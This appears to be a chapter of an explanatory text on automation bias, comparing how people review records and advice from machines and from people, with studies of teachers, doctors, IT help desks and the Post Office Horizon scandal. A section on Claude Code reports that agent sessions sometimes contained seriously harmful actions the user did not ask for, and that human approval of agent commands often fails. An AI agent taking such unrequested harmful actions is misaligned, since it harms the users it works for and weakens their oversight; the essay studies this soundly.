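The checking rule treats the chance of catching an error as fixed, but that chance may fall when errors are rare. In visual-search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though they are looking for them. Part of this can be rational. The reviewers from the earlier section had a d′, or ability to tell wrong records from right ones, of 1.53. If half of the records are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for objecting catches 78 per cent of the errors. If one record in 20 is wrong, the best threshold catches only 12 per cent, because objecting more readily would produce too many false alarms. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold catches 99 per cent of the errors when half of the records are wrong and 64 per cent when one in 20 is wrong.

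Checks are less valuable when they depend on judgement, because the reviewer may miss errors. If a record has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a conclusive £1 check is worth making when an error would cost more than £20. If the reviewer would catch only 64 per cent of errors, that threshold rises to about £31, even before counting the harm from false alarms. The lower detection rate gives the reviewer a better excuse for not checking, but it also gives his manager less reason to treat his approval as a safeguard.

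People can also miss rare errors for reasons unrelated to a sensible threshold. One is the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. A clerk may look at all 200 invoices, wanting to find the one that is wrong, and still overlook it. She isn't trying to save effort, so a larger bonus may not help her much.

### Telling saved effort from bias

An employer could start to separate the two explanations by recording what a reviewer looked at. Saving effort can explain weak automation bias, in which the technician never opens the employee's form. It can hardly explain strong automation bias, because by the time he has read the form he has done most of the work.

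Experimenters could also raise the reviewer's reward for catching an error until it matches what the organisation loses when an error is missed. If he then checks as often as the rule recommends, his earlier neglect came from his incentives. If he still skips easy checks, he probably underestimates the machine's error rate or trusts it for some other reason. Asking him to estimate the error rate would help show which.

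Planted errors can help show whether reviewers who do look at the records are adjusting sensibly when they catch fewer errors. When errors become rarer, a sensible reviewer will raise his threshold for flagging a record, but his ability to tell errors from correct records (d′) will stay the same. If d′ falls as well, a change of threshold cannot explain the decline.

A reviewer who is only saving effort should treat a machine's record and a person's record alike when they are equally reliable, equally easy to check and equally harmful if wrong. If he accepts the same entry more readily when he believes a scanner produced it, saving effort cannot be the whole explanation.

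## Does it matter whether a record is labelled human or machine?

Researchers can test whether people prefer human or machine records by showing them identical records and changing only the stated source. Suppose a hundred technicians each see a ticket that lists the same laptop as outdated. Half of them, chosen at random, see tickets that name a scanner as the source, and the rest see tickets that name an employee. If the technicians who see the scanner label accept the entry more often, the label is the likely cause, because the tickets are otherwise identical.

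If reviewers defer too much to machines, more wrong entries should survive under the scanner's name than under a person's. If they override machines too often, fewer should. If they are only saving effort, the label should make no difference unless they can use it to judge how likely the entry is to be wrong.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran this test with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the subject they taught, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had.

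The researchers had chosen the mark of 5 themselves, and it was always wrong by three points. It was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where the student had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student had one right answer and deserved 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

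| Suggested mark of 5 | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Effect of the AI label after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left a larger error if they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports a 22 per cent increase, which is the adjusted effect of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The adjustment accounts for differences between the groups in subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by 0.200, or about 14 per cent.

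When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. This result alone is weak evidence that the label did not matter, because the estimate is imprecise and its interval includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the effects for lenient and harsh marks differ significantly when they analyse all the teachers together.

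The harsh result is a fairly clear case of automation bias because the list of right and wrong answers was enough to determine the mark. Once a teacher had read it, knowing the source of the 5 didn't help her judge what the student deserved. A teacher who trusted the AI might have skipped the list to save effort, but reading five items would have taken little.

But the label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. When teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, their own marks still kept almost half of its three-point error if it was harsh, and nearly two thirds if it was lenient. Some probably stayed close to the 5 because it was already on the page, whoever had put it there. Others may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair mark. The experiment had no group that marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so it cannot separate these explanations.

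### Did the teachers think the AI was more competent?

After marking, the teachers rated the colleague or AI on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the ratings overlap and the researchers estimated each percentage separately. By their account, teachers kept more of the AI's harsh mark because they thought the AI was competent and accountable.

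But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, and the researchers suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. That could explain the smaller gap, but not why teachers deferred more to the grader they rated lower. Teachers also gave the ratings after the marking, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. The experiment provides much better evidence that the label had an effect than about why it did.

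The teachers' general opinions of AI marking do not explain the effect either. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let an AI grade and −1.33 for its ethical acceptability, though about half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. The effect on harsh marks was clear only among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because the intervals for some of the groups overlap.

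Each teacher marked only one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment measured only the harm from deferring to an AI. If teachers also accept more of an AI's correct marks, deferring could improve their marking when the AI is usually right. Real exercises seldom come with a list of which answers are correct, and the researchers say this ambiguity could make teachers either rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves.

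### Advice from people or from an algorithm

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga reported in 1998 that people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a type of advice program, than when the same argument came from a human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) cited this result, gave the preference its name and tested it with numerical advice. Participants could revise an estimate after seeing the average of other people's earlier estimates. Some read that this advice came from people, and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were accurate in a sense, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

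| What participants estimated | Weight of advice, people's label | Weight of advice, algorithm's label |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy a man in a photograph was | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart positions of ten songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants moved further towards the advice in all three tasks when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating task, and the academics wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

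Participants preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person chosen at random from a group of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the algorithm's (a weight of 1). They gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which fell short by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

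The preference for the algorithm also depended on the alternative. Logg and colleagues borrowed a forecasting task from Dietvorst's team and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was much the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from people having more confidence in their own estimate than in another participant's. The technician choosing between a scan and a stranger's form is closer to the people in the 88 per cent condition. None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst's participants turned against it after they had.

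Seventy experts who worked in American national security took less advice than 301 online participants did, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' because the experts had ignored so much of it. Reviewers with professional knowledge of their subject may therefore resist a correct automated record because they resist advice in general, in which case training them to trust machines would not address the cause.

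### A new tool and a familiar test

An experiment with doctors seems at first to contradict these results. It is reported in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the experiment, 372 Danish primary care doctors received descriptions of six patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. For some, the result came from a dipstick, a paper strip that changes colour in urine. For others, it came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical history and current dipstick result to predict what a laboratory would find.

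The researchers told both groups of doctors that their test gave a positive result for 80 per cent of infected patients and a negative result for 60 per cent of uninfected patients. Doctors who saw the dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw the AI's result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41 per cent) less.

This average combines two groups of doctors. About 34 per cent of those with the AI tool largely ignored it, moving their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. Only about 7 per cent ignored the dipstick to this extent. The other doctors with the AI tool responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick, but too weakly to a negative AI result.

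A negative result from either test should move a doctor further than a positive one. Infected patients are twice as likely as others to test positive (80 per cent against 40) but only a third as likely to test negative (20 per cent against 60). A doctor who thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of being infected should therefore raise that to 67 per cent after a positive result and lower it to 25 per cent after a negative one. The table compares these figures with those implied by the doctors' average behaviour, using the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated.

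| Result, starting from 50 per cent | Correct estimate | With the dipstick | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical training teaches doctors that a negative strip is good evidence against infection, whereas they had no such rule for the AI tool and treated its positive and negative results as equally strong. The error also affected treatment, as doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

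The doctors favoured a familiar instrument over an unfamiliar one. A technician might likewise trust the scanner he has used for ten years over a new language model that reads the same network data. The experiment does not show that doctors prefer people to machines, because neither source was a person; a dipstick produces its result by a chemical reaction. The results are compatible with those from Greece, since the same person could trust a well-known test most, an AI next and a colleague's opinion least.

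The doctors may also have had a good reason to give the AI's prediction less weight than a dipstick result. The prediction drew on the patient's earlier diagnoses and prescriptions, and the description of the patient already included other illnesses and current medicines. A doctor who had allowed for these facts in her first estimate should not count them again, whereas the dipstick result was new information.

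The second half of the experiment makes this explanation less likely. The doctors saw three more patients, each with a dipstick result and an AI prediction that pointed the same way. One group read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and the other that it had not. Correct reasoning would have led the first group to change their estimates by 7.3 points less than the second. But the two groups changed them by almost the same amount, although a message on every screen reminded the first group of the overlap. These doctors counted the same evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did, so they probably had not allowed for the overlap earlier, when nothing reminded them of it.

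### What many studies show together

Two large reviews published in 2025 combine the results of earlier experiments. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants, drawn from two decades of research on consumer responses to AI. On average, people were slightly less favourable towards AI than towards the alternative, by 0.21 of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56 times in 100. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. This twenty-year average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular reviewer will do in 2026.

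Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, try to explain why the results vary so much. According to MIT Sloan, they combined more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, that compared preferences for AI and for humans in specific situations. Coders rated how capable people would think the AI was in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human. For example, people tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

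This explanation fits the technician's work. Few people think reading a version number requires sympathy, and a scanner seems better at it than an employee. The explanation also fits what the Greek teachers said about marking. About three in four of those who wrote comments expressing reservations about AI raised ethical concerns, such as whether an AI could take a student's illness into account.

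This explanation fits less well with what the teachers did, since they kept more of the AI's harsh marks than of a colleague's. It also fits poorly with Logg's dating task, where participants gave more weight to the algorithm even though predicting whether one person will like another seems to depend heavily on the individuals. Because the explanation concerns how capable an AI seems, it can predict which source people will prefer, but not whether they are right to prefer it.

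### Why attitudes and choices can point in opposite directions

Much of this research measures what people think of advice or what they intend to do with it. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, studied a situation very like the technician's, in which two outside sources disagree. They showed 804 people interested in investing two recommendations about the same stock, one from an algorithm and one from a group of analysts. One source recommended buying and the other recommended selling. Participants rated how strongly they intended to follow each recommendation on a seven-point scale.

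People with a favourable view of algorithms rated the algorithm's recommendation 4.71 on average, compared with 2.98 among those with an unfavourable view. The gap was similar for the human analysts, whom people rated 4.42 if they had a favourable view of human experts and 2.99 if they had an unfavourable one. Attitudes therefore seem to predict which advice people will follow.

However, people who were more inclined to follow the algorithm were also more inclined to follow the analysts (correlation 0.37), although one recommended buying and the other selling. Nobody can follow both recommendations for the same share, so the ratings must partly reflect a general readiness to take advice. People who were more willing to take risks rated both sources higher, which also suggests this. Pal and colleagues did not make participants choose between the two sources, so we can't tell from the ratings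 whom they would have followed.

People's attitudes to automation can also differ from their choices because judging a policy is different from judging a single record. A teacher may say that AI should not grade students, perhaps because it cannot know that a student has been ill. When she has to decide whether a particular mark of 5 is right, she can still assume that a computer has added up the answers correctly.

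Stating an attitude is also easy for her, whereas changing the mark means deciding that someone or something else got it wrong. A survey only about AI leaves out her opinion of the alternative, just as a survey only about scanners would leave out the technician's opinion of employees' forms.

Averages can also make attitudes and behaviour appear to conflict. On average, the Greek teachers distrusted AI marking and deferred to its harsh marks, but the most distrustful teachers may not have been the ones who deferred. The Danish doctors' behaviour did match their attitudes, as those who wrote that they were sceptical of the AI tool, or that they could not see how it worked, were more likely to ignore its results.

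### When the label is evidence

Reviewers are sometimes right to treat the same entry differently because of its label. In the inventory example, 20 of 1,000 laptops are outdated, the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time and the employees' forms are right 90 per cent of the time. The scanner will list 68 laptops as outdated, 19 of them correctly, and the forms will list 116, 18 of them correctly. An entry of "outdated" therefore has a 28 per cent chance of being right if it comes from the scanner and a 16 per cent chance if it comes from a form.

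Suppose leaving an outdated laptop alone is four times as bad as a needless update. The technician should order an update whenever the chance that the laptop is outdated exceeds 20 per cent. If he can see only the entry and its source, he should act on the scanner's entry but ignore an identical one from the form. He is only using what he knows about the two sources, though in a label experiment his choices would look like a preference for machines.

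Once a reviewer opens the laptop and reads the version number himself, the label is no longer useful. If he still trusts the entry more under the scanner's name, he is biased. The Greek teachers were in nearly this position because the list of answers showed them the fair mark. The Danish doctors did not know the right answer, but the researchers told each of them how accurate the assigned test was. The figures were the same for the dipstick and the AI tool, so the two groups had little reason to respond so differently. Logg's participants knew neither the right answer nor how accurate the source was. They saw a number and the word "algorithm", and it was reasonable to guess that an algorithm would be more accurate than a group of strangers, although this one was not.

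People and machines tend to make different mistakes, which matters at work, but an experiment that presents the same record under each label also removes this difference. A technician who knows about it will doubt a scanner's record most when the laptop's name has recently changed, and an employee's record most when a restart is still pending.

Treating the two sources equally can be a mistake for the same reason. If the technician accepts "outdated" entries at the same rate whatever their source, a label experiment will show no bias. But he will be ordering updates based on forms that are wrong about five times in six, and trusting them as much as a scanner whose flags are nearly twice as likely to be right.

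## Routine IT work and high-stakes review compared

Once a company knows how its scanner and its employees' forms tend to go wrong, it does not have to ask the technician about every conflict. It can rank the two sources for each kind of fact and let the inventory software apply the ranking.

### Deciding conflicts in advance

Large organisations usually keep such an inventory in a configuration management database, which combines scans, purchase records and manual entries. ServiceNow's widely used version lets administrators rank the sources for each field, and keeps the value from the higher-ranked source when values conflict. A sensible ranking puts automated discovery first for installed software, and people first for ownership and purpose. A scanner can read a version number from the machine, but nothing on the machine shows that the finance team needs the machine for the year-end accounts.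 The scanner may also record who last logged in, which is a poor guide to who owns a laptop that colleagues borrow.

A fixed ranking of sources resolves every conflict over a field the same way. In the earlier example of 140 disputed laptops, always preferring the scan gets 95 right, while preferring the form whenever the scan is older gets 125 right. ServiceNow administrators can come closer to the second result by setting a time limit after which a lower-ranked source may replace a value that the higher-ranked source has not refreshed.

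The ranking saves the technician 140 decisions, but it also hides the conflicts from him. Conflicts are an easy way to spot likely errors, because the scan is wrong far more often on disputed laptops than on the rest. If the software discards the losing value, nobody can tell afterwards which entries were disputed. A company that stores both values can still send the technician to the disputed laptops that matter most.

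Rankings can also undo a technician's correction or keep it after it is out of date. Suppose he opens a laptop, finds that the scan is wrong and corrects the entry by hand. If scans outrank manual entries, tonight's scan may restore the mistake, and after this has happened a few times he will probably stop making corrections. Ranking manual entries higher protects his correction, but the record will still show it next year, even if the employee has installed three more updates and the scanner has detected them all correctly.

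### Suggested categories

Much IT work involves only one record, so there is nothing to rank. When an employee reports that her email has stopped working, help-desk software may suggest a category, an urgency and a team, and a clerk accepts or changes the suggestion. This sorting is called triage. In *Triage in Software Engineering*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 234 papers on automating it for software faults. They say automation is appealing because there are so many fault reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, handles around 300 a day, and no clerk can know the skills and workload of every developer who might take one.

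When people sort reports by hand, a report often passes from one developer to another until somebody can deal with it. This wastes time, but it reveals the mistake, because a team that receives the wrong ticket has a good reason to send it back. A wrong urgency rating may never be noticed. If the software marks a serious fault as minor and the clerk accepts that, the ticket waits in the queue with the minor ones.

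Accepted suggestions can mislead the software's developers too. If they train the next version on past tickets, they will probably treat any category the clerk left unchanged as correct. The mistakes she missed then become training examples. Because the developers also test the new version on these uncorrected tickets, its measured accuracy will be higher than its true accuracy.

### Proposed runbook edits

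A runbook is a set of written instructions for dealing with a known problem, such as a failed overnight job. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services that used AI agents, language models that can use software tools, to help keep its runbooks up to date. The trial lasted 17 weeks and covered 232 tickets. When a ticket arrived, one agent searched the runbooks and posted advice. When the ticket closed, another agent compared this advice with the steps that had solved the problem, treated any difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit. Eight engineers took weekly turns handling the tickets and deciding what to do with the suggestions.

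D'Antonio and Xie write that the engineers accepted most suggestions, but they give no acceptance or rejection rate. They describe one rejection, in which the agent recommended checking a log file that did not exist for that service, apparently because it had generalised from another service's runbook. They credit human review with keeping all incorrect information out of the runbooks. That claim is hard to support without an independent audit, since the team could know only about mistakes somebody noticed.

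The number of runbook changes is a poor substitute for an acceptance rate. The paper's text gives 28 changes over the 17 weeks, but its weekly tables list 28 in the first eight weeks and 21 in the remaining nine. If the total is 49, the team made about one change for every five tickets. That ratio does not show how many suggestions the engineers turned down, because some tickets may have revealed no gap and engineers may have made other changes for unrelated reasons.

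D'Antonio and Xie also think engineers updated the runbooks less when they were busy. Two busy weeks in the second phase, with 48 tickets and only 2 changes, support this. But engineers made 5 and 3 changes in two other weeks of that phase, which had 23 and 25 tickets, and none in a quiet week with 11 tickets. A workload effect is plausible, but these figures are too erratic to establish it.

The follow-up study, *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026), examined how the text changed. It repeats the figure of 28 changes, all written by people after the agent pointed out possible gaps. The collection grew from 57 to 78 documents. The study's measure of direct instructions fell by 23 per cent, while vague words such as "may" and "likely" became about 10 per cent more frequent and words of obligation such as "required" 18 per cent more frequent. A vaguer instruction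 can be better than one that was definite but wrong, and D'Antonio and colleagues do not treat any of these changes as a change in quality. They also did not measure whether the new text helped anyone solve a problem.

An error in a runbook can spread because the agent will consult the runbook when it advises on the next incident. An engineer who sees that the advice matches the runbook may feel reassured, even though the advice came from the runbook. D'Antonio and Xie recommend that the agent not see its own earlier feedback, for a similar reason. This only partly solves the problem, because a wrong suggestion that an engineer accepts becomes part of the runbook, where the agent will still read it.

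Acting on a runbook also requires safeguards that editing one does not. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, describes limits on what an automated change may touch, approval before it runs, a way to reverse it and a check of the result. The survey also notes that AI-written repair scripts have passed tests of whether they work, but that these tests do not show the scripts are safe to run on a live system. An engineer who has only read a script has even less basis for judging it safe.

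### What a falling rejection rate can mean

Fixify (2026), a vendor of help-desk automation, published figures from more than 40 customers, covering 147,351 actions in plans that AI agents drew up between March and June 2026. Analysts declined about a quarter of the actions, and the rejection rate fell from 27 to 16 per cent over the period. Fixify presents the analysts' decisions as training for the AI, which would make the fall a sign of better proposals.

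A fall in the number of actions declined could also mean worse review. Suppose that 24 of every 100 proposed actions are bad, and that analysts decline 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. They will decline about 27. If the AI improves until only 9 in 100 are bad and the analysts stay as careful, they will decline about 16. They will also decline about 16 if the AI does not improve and they become less careful, declining only half of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones. About 2 bad actions in 100 get past them if the AI has improved, and 12 do if they have become less careful. An organisation could tell these two cases apart by planting errors among the proposed actions, but not from an approval log.

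Fixify attributes roughly three quarters of failures to bad data, and says that in 48 per cent of failures the user, group or account was not where the agent expected it. The company has an interest in blaming its customers' directories, but the explanation is plausible because an old directory entry can easily mislead a scanner. Techstrong IT, a trade publication, adds that some of these "failures" occurred because somebody had already made the requested change. It also notes that the figures come from companies that had already chosen Fixify, and that analysts were more involved in work where mistakes may be harder to undo.

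### Approving an agent's commands

Help-desk analysts can compare a proposed action with a ticket, but a programmer who uses an AI agent may have to judge one command after another with little to go on except the text of each command and her memory of the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains unusually detailed figures on this kind of approval. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, and it can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the figures in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated classifier that blocks dangerous commands.

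Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the work plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The comparison gives this reading some support, because it shows that users of the same product can object often. But users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, and they may approve 97 per cent of commands because at least 97 per cent are harmless.

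By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Such a rule resembles the ranking in the asset database, since the user makes one decision about a whole class of cases. The rule is much riskier if the class is broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run allows almost anything a program can do.

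To test whether people noticed dangerous commands, Anthropic used 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

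Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. A second check by reviewers like these would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. People and software seem to have found the same commands difficult, as in the earlier comparison of human panels and GPT-5-mini.

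The test does not show how well programmers protect their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so by the checking rule they had little reason to examine a command. The test also does not show how well the testers or the classifier told dangerous commands from safe ones, because the post does not give the share of safe commands that each stopped. Blocking 89 per cent of all commands at random would have matched the classifier's result. The classifier is probably not that crude, since at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, only about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. But some of those blocks may have been mistakes, so the figure does not show how often the classifier stopped safe commands.

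Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5 per cent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is probably due in part to the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approve everything at a glance reach 50 prompts sooner than those who read each one. Unless the researchers timed the planted command in a way that rules this out, some of the decline may be due to a larger share of careless testers in the later group.

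Anthropic's evidence from real use has different weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. The comparison could look different across all sessions if the system flagged one kind more readily. Users also chose which mode to work in, and a language model graded the harm.

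### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's live services depend on. This is good advice if people review much better when more is at risk.

In surveys, IT workers say they want to keep some decisions for themselves. Action1 (2026), which sells software for installing security updates, surveyed over 1,000 system administrators and reports that 51 per cent would trust AI to assess how serious a missing update is, but only 17 per cent would let it decide independently when to update production servers. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) report that the 860 Microsoft developers they surveyed also wanted explicit limits on what AI tools may do. The developers wanted limits even on some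 tasks they thought AI could handle, depending on where they felt accountable and what they regarded as their own craft. Neither survey observed people reviewing work, so neither shows whether people make these decisions well when they keep them.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested how the gravity of a decision affects people's choice between a human expert and an algorithm. Some participants considered serious tasks, such as assessing brain scans or criminal cases, and others trivial ones, such as choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. The algorithm always had a 70 per cent chance of success and the human expert 60 per cent. Roughly half of the participants given serious tasks chose the human, compared with under 30 per cent of those given trivial ones.

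If everyone chose the algorithm, 70 decisions in 100 would succeed. With 30 per cent choosing the human, the number falls to 67, and with half choosing the human, to 65. These losses are modest, but the larger one occurred where failure would do the most damage. Accuracy matters more when the stakes are higher, which strengthens the case for the more accurate source. Some participants may have preferred a person for another reason, such as wanting somebody who could answer for a mistake. The stakes were also hypothetical, and the choices did not affect any real prison sentence or diagnosis.

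In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to their flight simulation, where participants could check the computer's instructions against other instruments. Some were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for a specific part of it. Those accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for a narrower part of the task, such as response speed, did not improve in the same way.

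This is better evidence that pressure can improve review, and it also suggests why pressure often fails. A technician whose manager counts closed tickets is accountable for the wrong thing. The earlier attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, and many of the radiologists and doctors in the medical experiments followed wrong advice even though they had trained for decisions with serious consequences. High stakes make checking more valuable, but reviewers still need a way to check, which the participants in the flight simulation had on the screen in front of them.

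### A shortfall in the accounts

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when that means is missing. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

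This was a routine record. Shops compare their tills with their takings every day, and small differences are common. Horizon's figure was also partly human-supplied, since it depended on what staff had keyed in. A shortfall could therefore mean theft, a typing mistake or a software fault.

The Horizon software did have faults. In one, named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, a screen failed to close after a member of staff recorded an £8,000 cash delivery. She pressed the key again, and the system recorded the delivery four times. The branch's accounts then showed £24,000 in cash that had never existed. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

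The Post Office generally held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls, and many made up the difference with their own money. Helpline staff wrongly told some callers that nobody else was having such trouble. The Post Office could also bring prosecutions itself, so the organisation claiming the loss also investigated it and decided whether to prosecute. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office. The accused often disputed the computer's record by saying that they had taken nothing and could not explain the figures.

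In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. By then, people had gone to prison and lost their homes and businesses, and some had died.

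Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Post Office had money and a reputation to protect, and it failed to disclose evidence of faults that would have helped the defendants. But general confidence in Horizon also made its figures seem like stronger evidence in a dispute than they were. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and a fault creates a serious false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, the software caused half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator. Millions of correct transactions do not make a particular shortfall much better evidence of theft, because branches that balance are never investigated.

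### The presumption that the computer was working

A common-law rule made this point harder to raise in English courts. A court presumes that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption developed around devices such as clocks and speedometers, and it saves people from having to prove that an ordinary watch kept time.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set a stricter rule for computers. Anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because modern systems were so complex that a certificate of good working order often meant little, and because the requirement could exclude reliable evidence on a technicality.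 Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Computers then fell under the same presumption as other machines, while Horizon was spreading through the Post Office's branches.

A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the computer may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. The prosecution must still prove its whole case beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, a sub-postmaster could say that the figure was wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about the system. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

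It is easy to tell when a clock has stopped, but software can work for thousands of customers and fail for one who presses a key twice. Evidence that software normally works is therefore weaker support for a single disputed entry than similar evidence would be for a clock reading. Requiring full proof for every digital record would demand too much, however, since criminal trials routinely rely on text messages and breath tests that nobody seriously disputes.

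The Ministry of Justice acknowledged this difficulty in January 2025, when it asked for evidence on how to reform the rule. The presumption was still in force then, but legislation may have changed it since, so anyone involved in a case in late 2026 would need to check. Even under the presumption, a court can take a dispute seriously if the defendant obtains the system's fault records early enough to use them.

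### When a routine record stops being routine

The same change could happen on a small scale in our laptop inventory. Suppose an intruder gets into the company's network through the employee's laptop. A manager finds the scan that listed the laptop as outdated, reads the employee's form saying she had updated it, and accuses her of lying. The scan is no more accurate than it was when the technician was deciding whether to order an update, but she would now lose her job if it were mistaken. Her accusers also control the evidence that might clear her, such as the directory entries and the scanner's logs.

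The same record can therefore belong in either column of this table, depending on what somebody does with it.

| | Routine IT work | High-stakes review |
|---|---|---|
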